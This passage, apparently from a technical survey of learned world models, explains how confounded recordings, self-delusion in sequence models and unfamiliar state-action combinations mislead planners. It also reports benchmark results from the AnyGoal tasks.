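A model that infers the context well can still fail when a tester gives it a history that combines two contexts. Suppose the history contains three pushes of the light block, each moving it 4 centimetres, followed by three pushes of the heavy block, each moving it 2 centimetres. If slides had no noise, neither weight could produce all six results, so the history would have probability zero under every θ and Bayes' rule would leave the posterior undefined.

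With the same 1-centimetre noise as before, each 4-centimetre slide multiplies the odds that the block is light by e² ≈ 7.4, and each 2-centimetre slide divides them by the same amount. After six pushes the odds are back to even. With a real light block, six pushes would leave the odds even or lower less than 1% of the time. If training had included blocks of every weight in between, the predictor would predict with some confidence that this one slides about 3 centimetres, which is wrong for both blocks. A learned encoder may produce an entirely different output, because no training example constrained its output for such a history.

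Testers can create mixed histories by accident. Suppose they score a splice from run 12 to run 30 one step at a time, using the recorded observations as input. From the second step onward, the history contains transitions from both runs. If the blocks in the two runs had different weights, the model receives contradictory evidence about a single block.

The next push would move the light block 4 centimetres and the heavy block 2, but neither block could have produced the history that the model received. No prediction is correct in this case, so an error does not indicate a flaw in the model. More training data of the same kind would not help, because no episode in that environment could contain that history. Similarly, TabWM's score of 0.006 with shuffled consequences is not a defect, because the shuffled executions did not describe any world that the model could have identified.

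The conclusion is different if the context can switch during an episode, for example because somebody may swap the blocks. The mixed history is then possible, and a good model should rely mainly on the last three pushes. A tester therefore needs to know whether the context can switch before attributing the error to the model.

A comparison can help separate the two explanations. The tester makes some splices from runs with the same block and others from runs with different blocks, matching the visible states equally closely in both sets. If the model fails only when the blocks differ, the hidden weight is the likely cause. If it fails just as often when the block is the same, the tester has to look for another cause, such as missing training data or a poorly trained network.

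## Actions chosen for reasons the model does not see

A model can learn the wrong effect of an action even when every episode obeys the same rule. This can happen when premise 2 fails because whoever chose the actions knew something the model does not receive. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver who brakes for a pedestrian the car's camera cannot see yet. The pedestrian then walks into view. A model trained on the camera's recordings could learn that braking makes people appear in front of the car, and a planner using this model to avoid collisions might never brake.

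### A driver who sees the load

The second cart described earlier shows the size of the error. It is empty half the time, and a push moves it 2 metres when empty and 1 metre when loaded. Because the load changes at random before every step, it counts as fresh noise and premise 1 holds. Suppose the driver can see the load and pushes on 90% of the steps when the cart is empty and 30% of the steps when it is loaded, while the model receives only the position.

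The driver pushes on 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 60% of all steps, and the cart is empty on 0.45 / 0.6 = 75% of those. A model trained on squared error therefore predicts that a push moves the cart 0.75 · 2 + 0.25 · 1 = 1.75 metres, which is the correct average for the driver's own pushes. A planner that chooses pushes without seeing the load will push the empty and the loaded cart equally often, so its pushes will average 1.5 metres. The error grows over longer plans. If the track ends after 18 metres, a model that has learned the driver's frequencies predicts a 53% chance that ten pushes will send the cart off the end, but the true chance is 5%.

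The model would learn 1.25 metres from recordings of a driver with the opposite habit, who pushed mostly loaded carts, and the correct 1.5 metres from recordings of a driver who ignored the load. The learned rule changes with the behaviour policy, although the cart is the same in all three cases. If the dataset mixed episodes from these drivers, a chi-square test of homogeneity could wrongly reject a shared rule.

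A splice would not expose the error, because its reference outcome comes from a push the driver chose to make, and those pushes average 1.75 metres, as the model predicts. An action transplant with a simulator fork would expose it, because the tester imposes the push regardless of the load.

### When observing an action is as good as imposing it

The two averages correspond to two different probabilities. The *observational* probability p(s′ | h, a) describes what followed history h in the recordings when the operator chose a. It is the mixture that a pooled model learns, with weights p(c | h, a) on the possible values of c, the quantity that the input omits. The *interventional* probability p(s′ | h, do(a)) describes what would follow if somebody set the action to a, regardless of what the operator would have chosen. It combines the same transition rules with different weights:

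p(s′ | h, do(a)) = Σ p(c | h) · T_c(s′ | h, a)

For the cart, the weight on "empty" is 0.75 in the observational mixture and 0.5 in the interventional one.

*WhatIf* proves that the two probabilities are equal under three main conditions. *Consistency* means that a recorded action has the same result it would have had if somebody had imposed it. This fails if, for example, the log records both a nudge and a shove as "push". *No hidden confounding* means that, given the history, the operator's choice carries no information about what each possible action would lead to. *Positivity* means that the operator sometimes chooses a after h, since otherwise there are no data for estimating p(s′ | h, a). The proof also assumes that imposing an action changes only how the action comes about. Under these conditions, the two sets of weights are equal.

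*WhatIf* also points out that a hidden quantity does not necessarily create confounding. If an operator steers the robot arm from the same camera footage that the model receives, the block's weight is hidden from both, and the operator's choices reveal nothing about it beyond what the footage shows. The choices can reveal more if the joystick lets the operator feel the weight. Gasse and colleagues consider Atari games a safe case because a human player is unlikely to know anything about the machine's internal state beyond the picture and sound. Confounding is often a greater risk with robots. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026), for example, describes data collected in controlled settings with better sensors than the deployed robot will have.

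### Different environments, identical recordings

More recordings of the same kind cannot correct these errors. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) shows this with two small constructions. Each is a pair of environments in which a single choice between actions 0 and 1 is followed by an outcome Y.

In the first construction, the operator always chooses action 0, which gives Y = 0 in both environments. Action 1 would give Y = 0 in one environment and Y = 1 in the other. Because the operator never takes action 1, positivity fails and the recordings from the two environments are identical.

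The second construction uses a hidden coin Z, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The operator sees the coin and copies it, so A = Z. In the first environment, the action determines the outcome (Y = A). In the second, the coin determines the outcome (Y = Z) and the action has no effect. In both environments, half of the recordings show action 0 followed by outcome 0, and half show action 1 followed by outcome 1. But if someone imposes action 1 regardless of the coin, the probability that Y = 1 is 1 in the first environment and 1/2 in the second. Both actions are already common in the recordings, so better coverage of actions would not help distinguish the environments.

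Yu then calculates how much regret this uncertainty can cause. Regret is the difference between the best achievable expected outcome and the one a learner's policy achieves. The calculation uses another pair of environments in which one action is missing from the recordings. The operator always takes action 0, which gives 1/2. Action 1 gives 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. A learner that has only the recordings cannot tell the environments apart, so it must choose action 1 with the same probability p in both. Its regret is (1 − p)/2 in the first and p/2 in the second, so the larger of the two is at least 1/4 for any p. A learner that imitates the operator never tries action 1, and its worst-case regret is 1/2. A single trial of action 1 identifies the environment, after which a learner can achieve zero regret.

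With the hidden coin, by contrast, a planner whose goal is Y = 1 loses nothing by choosing action 1, which is at least as good as action 0 in both coin environments. The uncertainty matters once action 1 carries a penalty. With a penalty of 1/4, the action is worth taking where Y = A but not where Y = Z. Imposing action 1 once may also fail to show which environment applies, because Y = 1 follows half the time even where the action has no effect.

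### Models that receive less than the policy did

A developer can also create confounding by accident. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies *partial models*, which leave out some observations to save computation. For example, a partial model may predict the final reward from a starting state and a list of actions, without predicting the images in between. Anything that the policy used but the model leaves out then acts as a confounder, even if the agent recorded it.

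In their example, an agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. A plan to visit the forest and hug whichever bear is there therefore earns 0.25 on average. But an experienced agent mostly hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies, so in its recordings a visit followed by a hug nearly always earns 1. A partial model therefore predicts a reward close to 1 for the plan.

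This error leads to a bad decision if the agent can also stay at home and earn 0.6. Even the best behaviour in the forest, hugging teddies and running from grizzlies, earns only 0.5. Rezende and colleagues trained models on data from an agent that visited the forest half the time and then acted correctly with probability 0.9. In such data 90% of the hugs go to teddies, so a partial model should predict 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.85 for visiting and hugging. A policy trained inside the partial model earned less than 0.6 in the real environment, while the model predicted more than that.

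Their remedy is to give the model a variable z that lies between what the agent saw and what it did. One option is the action that the agent intended, before an exploration step occasionally replaced it with a random one. Once z is known, the executed action depends only on chance, and

p(y | do(a)) = Σ p(z) · p(y | z, a)

where y is the outcome and the sum runs over the values of z. Statisticians call this *backdoor adjustment*. Suppose that the agent always intends to hug teddies and run from grizzlies. The model learns that each intention occurs half the time. It also learns that hugs earn −0.5 on the rare occasions when exploration turned an intended escape into a hug. Its prediction for the planned hug is then 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−0.5) = 0.25, which is correct. Without exploration, the data would contain no such hugs and positivity would fail.

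When z was the intended action, the policy trained inside the model learned to stay at home, and the model predicted its reward correctly. The correction also improved planning in a small version of Pac-Man. In a three-dimensional maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right, the corrected model generated food in about half of its rollouts, which is the correct rate, while the uncorrected model generated it too often.

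The uncorrected model does not always fail badly. Rezende and colleagues found that the planning method of MuZero, a game-playing system that uses a partial model, performed surprisingly well, partly because its estimate of the reward after the first action is still correct. At that point, the agent has not yet reacted to anything the model leaves out. The corrected model can only evaluate policies that depend on the starting state, the actions and z, so evaluating a policy that depends on any other feature requires new data and retraining.

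A model that predicts each observation in turn, with the earlier ones as input, avoids this problem if the policy used only those observations. But the problem can return if the model's memory is short. For example, a human operator may pull harder because a drawer was stuck a minute ago, but a model that receives only the last few steps has no record of the drawer sticking.

### Planned actions as false evidence

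In a rollout, planned actions become part of the history, and a model may treat them as if the operator had chosen them. Consider the first cart, whose load stays the same throughout an episode, with the same informed driver and a model that remembers past steps. Suppose the driver has not pushed for two steps. The cart has not moved, so its motion gives no information about the load. But the driver waits on 10% of steps when the cart is empty and on 70% when it is loaded, so two waits lower the probability that the cart is empty from 50% to 2%. If the driver then pushes, the model predicts that the cart will move about 1.06 metres, which is correct for the driver's own episodes.

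Suppose a planner waits twice and then pushes. The planner cannot see the load, so its waits carry no information about the load, and its push moves the cart 1.5 metres on average. The model receives the same history as before and still predicts 1.06 metres.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of error *self-delusion*. The paper studies sequence models that learn from an expert's recorded actions and observations and then generate actions themselves. In its simplest example, an expert knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that one, so the opened box always contains the prize in the recordings. A model that picks a box at random and treats the choice as the expert's will predict a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

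The correction is to leave the choice of action out of the evidence. If θ is the hidden quantity and the expert chose action a and observed o, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) · π(a | θ) · p(o | θ, a)

If the model chose the action itself, without knowing θ, the middle factor must go:

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) · p(o | θ, a)

Ortega and colleagues compared the two formulas on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which arm is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that uses the first formula multiplies the odds that an arm is the best by six whenever it pulls that arm itself. If the arm then pays nothing, the model cuts those odds to a third, so even a failed pull doubles them overall. In three runs of twenty pulls, this model settled on a wrong arm twice. With the second formula, the model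 tried more arms at first, and in all three runs at least four of its last five pulls were of the best arm.

The model of the expert is exactly right here, so Ortega and colleagues treat self-delusion as separate from the problem of learning from confounded data. They expect self-delusion to have little effect when observations quickly reveal the hidden quantity. For example, the distance the cart moves after one push shows whether it is empty.

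If an expert is available during training, the agent can act while the expert shows what they would have done at each point. Training the agent to predict the expert's answers from histories that contain its own actions removes the error. This is not possible with recordings alone, because the rest of a recorded episode no longer applies once the agent picks a different action. Ortega and colleagues warn against continuing with another episode that began with the agent's action. The expert in that episode may have chosen the action because the hidden quantity was different. They stress that this would remain a problem even if the dataset contained every possible sequence.

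### Recording the reasons and trying the actions

The most direct fix is to record what the operator saw and give it to the model. Gasse and colleagues illustrate this with a door, two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B when it is green. A colour-blind person should press A, which works 60% of the time, compared with 40% for B.

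Suppose that the recordings come from somebody who can see the colour and presses A on 90% of red lights and 40% of green ones. In these recordings, A opens the door on 77% of presses and B on 80%. A model that does not receive the colour therefore ranks the buttons the wrong way round. If the recordings include the colour, the correct probabilities follow from averaging over it:

p(open | do(button)) = Σ p(light) · p(open | light, button)

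When the recordings omit the reasons, a related quantity can sometimes be used as a proxy. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses such proxies to correct the expected reward, but its transition model remains an average weighted by the recorded policy's choices. For the cart, that model would still give 1.75 metres.

Another repair is to impose actions and record what follows. Choosing actions at random removes confounding, but Rezende and colleagues note that a random policy needs an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting parts of a complex environment. Imposed actions also help distinguish what an action changes from what varies along with it. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) adds distracting signals to control tasks and finds that a model trained on ordinary rollouts can wrongly attribute them to the action. In one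 reaching task, a method chose six signals based on how well the action could be inferred from them. Two of the six were distractors, and the return fell from 929 to 28.

Gasse and colleagues fit one model with a hidden variable to both a large set of recordings and a small number of trials. The hidden variable changes and produces observations in the same way in both datasets, but it can influence the choice of action only in the recordings. They tested the method on the door and on Tiger, a standard problem with a hidden state, using 512 recorded samples and a growing number of trials. The method needed fewer trials to learn the true transition probabilities than a model trained on the trials alone or one trained on all the data as if there were no confounding. A later version of the work, *Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that naive pooling makes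 an agent learn more slowly than it would from its own trials alone. The method assumes that the recordings and the trials come from the same environment, so this repair of premise 2 depends on a shared rule.

### Bounds when the reasons stay hidden

Confounded recordings put bounds on an action's effect even without trials. The person at the door pressed A and opened it on 54% of all occasions, and imposing A on those occasions would have opened it too. The effect of A is unknown on the 30% of occasions when the person pressed B, so the probability that A opens the door lies between 54% and 84%. The same reasoning gives 24% to 94% for B, so the recordings alone do not show which button is better. Gasse and colleagues prove a version of these bounds for longer plans. The gap between the upper and lower bound is 1 minus the product of the recorded policy's probabilities for the planned actions.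 If each of these is 0.6, the gap is 0.4 for one step and 0.994 for ten, so the ten-step bounds rule out almost nothing.

Tighter bounds require an assumption about how strongly the hidden information influenced the operator. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, uses a limit Γ on how far this information can raise or lower the odds of an action. With Γ = 2, it can at most double or halve them. For one push of the cart with the informed driver, the formulas give these ranges:

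| Assumed limit | Average distance of an imposed push |
|---|---|
| Γ = 1 (no hidden influence) | 1.75 metres |
| Γ = 2 | 1.65 to 1.80 metres |
| Γ = 6 | 1.50 to 1.83 metres |
| No limit | 1.45 to 1.85 metres |

The true average is 1.5 metres, which is outside the range for Γ = 2. The driver's overall odds of pushing are 1.5, but they rise to 9 when the cart is empty, so the smallest valid Γ is 6. Nobody can calculate this from the recordings, because they do not include the load, so somebody has to choose Γ from knowledge of how the driver worked.

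These bounds also assume that the hidden quantity is drawn afresh at every step. Bruns-Smith found that when it persists, as the first cart's load or a patient's income does, the existing bounds are too wide for practical use, even with confounding at only one step. Most research on such bounds has focused on evaluating a given policy, according to *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026). In *Off-policy Predictive Control with Causal Sensitivity Analysis*, Marmarelis, Hasan and colleagues (2025) use them in planning and allow the hidden influence to persist from step to step. Their method sets a limit on the confounding between whole sequences of future actions and states, and the planner accounts for the resulting bounds when it compares actions. Tests on a wide range of simulated random processes suggest that controllers earn higher rewards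 with this method if the limit is well calibrated.

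## Familiar states and actions in unfamiliar combinations

If every episode obeys the same rule and the operators acted only on what the model receives, premises 1 and 2 hold. Premise 3 still fails if a recombined rollout needs a combination of state and action that no episode contains, and the rollout can then go wrong. For example, an arm position, a block position and a push may each occur somewhere in the training data but never together.

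### The gap between separate and joint coverage

Suppose the arm and the block can each be in ten positions, and the operator has five kinds of push. Ten recorded steps can include every arm position, every block position and every kind of push, yet cover only 2% of the 500 possible combinations.

Nam and colleagues define this difference precisely. Let z₁, …, z_K be the factors of the state, such as the arm's position and the block's angle. The *joint training support* is the set of combinations (z₁, …, z_K, a) that occur at some step of some training episode. The *product of the separate supports* is the set of all combinations of values that each occur somewhere in training:

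Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_K × A

The *combinatorial gap* is the set of state-action pairs in the product that are missing from the joint support. A plan that enters the gap pairs a familiar position with a familiar action that was never recorded there, whereas a plan that takes the arm to an unvisited part of the table involves a new position. Goal-directed recordings tend to leave large gaps because, for example, an operator who wants the block on a target seldom pushes it off.

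A perfect fit to the training data does not determine what a model predicts in the gap. Suppose the operator always pushes with one unit of force when the block is at 0 centimetres and with two units when it is at 10, and the block ends up at 2 and 14 centimetres. Two models fit these recordings exactly:

s′ = s + 2a  and  s′ = 1.2s + 2

The model on the right ignores the action. For a two-unit push at 0 centimetres, the models predict 4 and 2, and the recordings give no reason to prefer either.

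One recording of a one-unit push at 10 centimetres, which ends at 12, would rule out the model that ignores the action. It would also settle the missing case if the true rule F is additive, meaning that it is a function of the state plus a function of the action. Three outcomes then determine the fourth:

F(0, 2) = F(10, 2) + F(0, 1) − F(10, 1) = 14 + 2 − 12 = 4

Dong and Ma (2022) prove in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* that additive models can extrapolate to new combinations of inputs if each input keeps roughly the same distribution and the inputs do not vary too closely together in training. The second condition fails in the two original recordings, where force and position are perfectly correlated. Dong and Ma also point out that without further assumptions, even a two-layer neural network has no such guarantee. *Additive Decoders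 for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) likewise concludes that an image-generating network must have a restricted form to extrapolate to new combinations.

In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to draw two simple figures from the position, shape, size and colour of each. In training, one figure always kept a standard appearance while the other varied freely. An ordinary network scored an R² of 0.948 on pictures like those in training, but −0.500 over all combinations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always drawing the average picture. A network with a separate part for each figure and a fixed rule for overlaying them scored 0.957 and 0.951 on the same two tests. The ordinary network scored 0.931 when its training data contained random combinations, so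 it was capable of drawing the full range of pictures.

The better network had the overlay rule built in. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a model generalises in this way when it has the right rule for combining the parts and the data show each part fully. If one figure always hides half of the other, the data do not determine what the hidden half looks like.

### The AnyGoal tasks

Nam and colleagues built the AnyGoal benchmark to test world models on familiar states and actions in unfamiliar combinations. They took four existing simulated tasks and changed only the goal, creating eight variants with 400 episodes each. The models train only on the base tasks.

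| Base task | Free-space variant | Contact-rich variants |
|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom:** move through a gap between two rooms | **TR-Route:** follow a triangular route | None |
| **Push-T:** push a T-shaped block onto a target | **Avoid-T:** steer around the block to a corner | **Stack-T:** lay the block across the target, facing the other way. **Anti-goal:** push the block from the target to a corner |
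| **Insert-Peg:** put a peg into a slot with a jointed arm | **Avoid-Peg:** move around the target box without touching the peg | **Extract-Peg:** pull the peg out and carry it away |
| **Cube:** pick up a cube and move it | **Cube-Hop:** move and turn the gripper without the cube | **Cube-Diagonal:** hold the cube by opposite edges |

Three checks test whether each factor of a variant stays within the range of its base task. At least 99% of the variant's values must lie between the lowest and highest training values. At least 95% must have a Mahalanobis distance from the training mean, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the data, at or below the 99th percentile for training values. At least 95% must also lie where the estimated density of training data exceeds its 1st percentile. The range check excludes angles because they wrap around. Every factor passed, though some narrowly.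 For example, 95.7% of the actions in TR-Route met the density requirement.

Another density estimate covers the whole combination of action, agent, object and target. It measures the share of a variant's combinations that lie in regions reasonably common in the base task, so a low share means the variant lies largely in the gap. The estimate uses 4 numbers per step for TwoRoom, 7 for Push-T, 18 for Cube and 33 for Insert-Peg. It is easiest to interpret for the tasks with fewer dimensions, because in 33 dimensions even a new episode of the base task may be far from every recorded point.

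Since the rule stays the same, a failure could come from the new combinations or from unfamiliar images. To separate these causes, Nam and colleagues also trained three predictors on the true state. Two are transformers, one that receives the action at every layer and one that receives it only at the input. The third is a small generative model.

All models plan with the cross-entropy method. The goal is the state that a recorded episode reached 25 steps after the starting point, so it is always reachable. The planner carries out all 25 planned actions before it receives a new observation. Each attempt ends after 50 steps, so the planner can make at most two plans.

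### Planning from the true state

The table gives planning success for the three true-state predictors. The last column gives the mean squared error of a single prediction spanning five simulator steps, for the transformer with the action in every layer. The errors for the variants are the base-task errors multiplied by the reported ratios.

| Task | Action in every layer | Action at the input | Generative | Prediction error |
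|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0.000005 |
| TR-Route (free) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0000002 |
| Push-T | 93% | 92% | 89% | 0.000005 |
| Avoid-T (free) | 100% | 99% | 99% | 0.000006 |
| Stack-T (contact) | 71% | 67% | 54% | 0.0024 |
| Anti-goal (contact) | 81% | 81% | 76% | 0.0003 |
| Insert-Peg | 74% | 71% | 71% | 0.0035 |
| Avoid-Peg (free) | 92% | 89% | 81% | 0.0051 |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 17% | 25% | 19% | 0.19 |
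| Cube | 30% | 21% | 25% | 0.00006 |
| Cube-Hop (free) | 95% | 58% | 79% | 0.0008 |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 19% | 11% | 19% | 0.053 |

Planning was at least as good as in the base task in every free-space variant, but worse in every contact-rich variant. For the two transformers, prediction error in the contact-rich variants rose by a factor of 13 to about 1,000.

The largest factors are relative to very small base errors. On Cube-Diagonal, the transformer's error in the table is 940 times its base error of 0.00006. The generative predictor's error on the same variant fell to 0.58 of its base value, but that base value was 0.052. If both models scale the state in the same way, the generative predictor was about as inaccurate on the original task as the transformer was on the variant.

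Prediction sometimes got worse in free space too. On Cube-Hop, the transformers' errors rose 14-fold and 30-fold while their planning success rose. Nam and colleagues explain that a planner needs only one action sequence that reaches the goal, and that many such sequences exist in free space. Moving an arm is also easier than moving an arm and a cube, so the rise in success from 30% to 95% does not mean that the model became more accurate.

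The contact results are also hard to interpret, because pulling a peg out and carrying it away might be harder than inserting it, even for a model trained on that task. AnyGoal is only a test set, so there is no model trained on the variants to help measure how much of the loss comes from missing combinations. Adding the variants' transitions to the training data would test this directly. But greater difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the several-hundredfold rise in error on Stack-T, since the base task also consists of pushing the same block.

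### Models that learn from images

The five models that start from images are more varied. LeWorldModel is the small latent model that lost accuracy on the tilted table. The Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM) has the same encoder and predictor but also learns to infer the action from consecutive encodings. DINO-WM predicts the features of a fixed, pretrained image encoder. DriftWorld generates pixels, and IRASim generates compressed video. Their planning success was:

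| Task | LeWorldModel | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 89% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 76% |
| TR-Route (free) | 81% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 62% |
| Push-T | 85% | 85% | 74% | 43% | 5% |
| Avoid-T (free) | 27% | 85% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Stack-T (contact) | 46% | 32% | 41% | 19% | 4% |
| Anti-goal (contact) | 57% | 51% | 42% | 14% | 5% |
| Insert-Peg | 27% | 70% | 35% | 63% | 2% |
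| Avoid-Peg (free) | 28% | 74% | 37% | 69% | 35% |
| Extract-Peg (contact) | 6% | 24% | 11% | 19% | 9% |
| Cube | 31% | 73% | 60% | 31% | 11% |
| Cube-Hop (free) | 7% | 75% | 89% | 49% | 6% |
| Cube-Diagonal (contact) | 27% | 52% | 55% | 35% | 7% |

The contrast with the true-state predictors is clearest on Avoid-T, where they reached at least 99% of goals, while DINO-WM fell from 74% to 11% and DriftWorld from 43% to zero. In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) had found a similar weakness in their own version of DINO-WM. It reached 94% of goals taken from expert Push-T episodes and 12% of those from a random policy's episodes, although they did not check whether each factor stayed familiar.

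One possible cause is that new combinations of familiar factors can produce unfamiliar images. An encoder that reads the agent's position correctly when the agent is beside the block may misread it elsewhere. The dynamics model then starts from the wrong state, however well it has learned the rule.

TwoRoom rules out this cause because only the agent's position changes in the image, and TR-Route uses familiar positions. Over five successive predictions, all five image models were more accurate on TR-Route than on the base task, and DriftWorld's error was about a hundredth of its base-task value. But planning success fell from 90% to 73% for DriftWorld, from 89% to 81% for LeWorldModel, and from 76% to 62% for IRASim. SMWM and DINO-WM stayed at 100%.

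Nam and colleagues suggest that a learned representation can distort the distances the planner relies on. If two distant positions have similar encodings, a plan that ends in the wrong place can still get a good score. DriftWorld and IRASim score plans by comparing pixels, which has a similar weakness. Once a small agent's positions in two images no longer overlap, the pixel difference is about the same however far apart those positions are.

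Prediction error was a poor guide to planning success in other tasks too. DriftWorld failed every attempt on Avoid-T, although its one-step error was 29% lower there than on Push-T. SMWM's one-step error on Cube-Hop was 84 times its base error, yet its planning success rose slightly.

Access to the true state did not guarantee better plans either. On the original Cube task, SMWM succeeded in 73% of attempts and the best true-state predictor in 30%. The true-state planner minimises the distance to the goal across all 15 numbers in the state, including the gripper's opening and velocity and the cube's orientation, which the success criterion ignores. It may have favoured plans that matched these numbers at the expense of the positions that determine success. The true-state results are better evidence of how performance changes between a task and its variants than of how well a perfect encoder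 would perform.

### Action sensitivity

A model can fail on an unfamiliar combination because it has learned the expert's habits instead of the effect of the action. In Push-T, the expert nearly always moves the agent towards the block when the two are far apart. A model can predict this movement from the state alone, and will then be wrong when the action moves the agent away.

To look for this shortcut, Nam and colleagues hold a training state s fixed, replace its recorded action a with other actions, and measure how much the model's response changes:

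S(s) = (1/|A′|) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

The sum runs over a fixed set A′ of nine test actions, and φ is the model's internal representation. For LeWorldModel, the score averages over the outputs of the predictor's layers. In TwoRoom and Push-T, the test actions form a grid of movements in the plane. The Insert-Peg arm takes five motor commands, and a grid of commands would not give evenly spaced movements, so the researchers tried recorded actions from one typical state, discarded unusual ones, and kept nine that moved the hand to roughly evenly spaced points.

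In all four base tasks, sensitivity was lower where the expert's behaviour was most uniform. These regions include the approach to the gap in TwoRoom, the approach to the block in Push-T, and low gripper positions in Cube, where the expert mostly moves vertically. One explanation, from *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026), is that expert demonstrations have to be almost deterministic when success tolerates little variation. A model trained on them may respond to a different action by predicting the expert's usual result or hallucinating an implausible one.

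A low sensitivity score does not prove that the model is wrong. Near the gap between the rooms, for example, walls block some movements. The score also measures a change inside the network, which later layers may amplify or remove. Simulator forks would show whether the model's sensitivity falls more than the action's actual effect does.

### When every part is familiar

Covering every combination is impractical for a robot with many joints and objects, but it may also be unnecessary. Nam and colleagues give conditions under which a model predicts correctly in the gap. They divide the dynamics into regimes, such as free motion, contact and grasping, and write the next value of each factor as

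z′ₖ = Tₖ,ᵣ(uₖ)

where r is the regime and uₖ contains only the few parts of the state and action that affect factor k. Suppose the model has learned each of these mechanisms with an error of at most εₖ on the inputs that occur in training. If a new combination uses only inputs that training covered in the same regime, then

total error ≤ √(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

The proof follows directly from the assumptions. Even when the combination is new, each mechanism receives an input within its own training range, so it doesn't have to extrapolate and its error is at most εₖ. The squared errors of the factors add up to the squared error of the whole state.

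Avoid-T fits this argument well. When the agent moves freely, its next position depends on its current position and the action, and the block stays still. Because the block's position varies across the Push-T recordings, the agent moves left from a given position in some episodes and right in others. The recordings can therefore cover most pairs of agent position and action, even though they rarely show the agent moving away from a distant block.

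In *MoCoDA*, Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for finite sets of states. The amount of data required depends mainly on the number of inputs to each local mechanism, not on the number of complete states. The saving in data is smaller when there are many regimes, and the number of regimes is likely to grow exponentially with the number of interacting parts.

Pitis and colleagues tested the idea on a robot that sweeps boxes across a table with a hook. In each recording, the robot swept one of two boxes to a side and left the other in the centre, but the test required both boxes on the same side. Two learning algorithms trained on the recordings succeeded in 2% and 1% of attempts. The researchers then added new combinations of box positions and used a learned model to predict what would follow. Success rose to 15% and 26% when the model was an ordinary network, and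 to 65% and 84% when the network was restricted to the correct local dependencies.

A simpler navigation task allowed a direct comparison of the models' prediction errors. The ordinary network was more accurate on the training distribution, with an error of 0.0014 against 0.0023 for the restricted one. On new combinations of covered parts, the ordinary network's error rose to 0.0095 and the restricted network's to 0.0033. On states and actions drawn at random, which could also contain uncovered parts, the errors were 0.044 and 0.020, respectively. The restricted network was still more accurate, but its error was about six times as large as on combinations of covered parts.

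The restricted networks received a mask that identified which inputs mattered in each situation. A world model trained on camera recordings would also have to learn which inputs matter.

### Contact and the problem of regimes

The argument's conditions may not hold during contact, starting with the requirement that each mechanism have few inputs. While the agent in Push-T touches the block, the block's movement depends on the agent's position, the block's position and angle, and the two-dimensional action. These are the same seven numbers as in the joint density estimate, so covering this mechanism's inputs means covering their joint combinations.

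In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) calculated how strongly each variable in the next state responds to each variable in the current state and action in eight simulated control tasks. In four tasks, every current state variable affected every next-state variable at some point. In the other four, between 5% and 19% of these state dependencies never appeared. In all eight tasks, every action variable affected every next-state variable at some point.

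Many dependencies were absent part of the time. For example, fewer variables affected one another when a simulated finger was not touching the object it had to spin. These tasks mostly involve a single linked body, so a table with several separate objects may have fewer dependencies. Even so, dependencies are sparse mainly during free motion, when prediction is already easier.

An ordinary two-layer network trained on this data did not recover the pattern. It kept many small dependencies that do not exist in the simulator, even when Pandaram and colleagues also trained it to match the true responses. A trained network can therefore violate the sparsity condition even when the physics satisfies it.

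The model must also choose the correct regime. Suppose the agent moves 3 centimetres to the right. If the block is 5 centimetres away, the agent moves freely, but if it is 2 centimetres away, the agent hits it. The regime therefore depends on the agent's position, the block's pose and the action together. If the model wrongly chooses free motion for a new combination, it will apply a mechanism that may be accurate elsewhere, and the predicted agent will pass through the block. *WhatIf* accordingly treats the pattern of interactions as dependent on the action.

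Methods that build new training examples by recombining recorded ones face the same difficulty. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) allows swapping parts of two transitions only if the result stays in the same regime. Putting a block from one recording in the path of an arm from another would break this condition. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) uses a learned measure of the action's influence to separate the parts. It does not apply that measure to the new combinations, because they lie outside the data the measure was learned from, so it accepts that a small share of the transitions may be impossible.

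In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025), an agent chooses actions to find out what causes a switch from one set of dependencies to another. Recordings of an expert alone may not reveal this if they cover only one set.

Cube-Diagonal also fails the condition that training must cover each mechanism's inputs. The gripper's angle and the cube's orientation each stay within their training ranges, but the recordings contain only grasps on parallel faces. Nam and colleagues describe the edge grasp as a new contact regime. Their proposition gives no guarantee in this case, so the large errors are consistent with it. They present the proposition as one sufficient condition, and it assumes the model has already identified the regimes and mechanisms.

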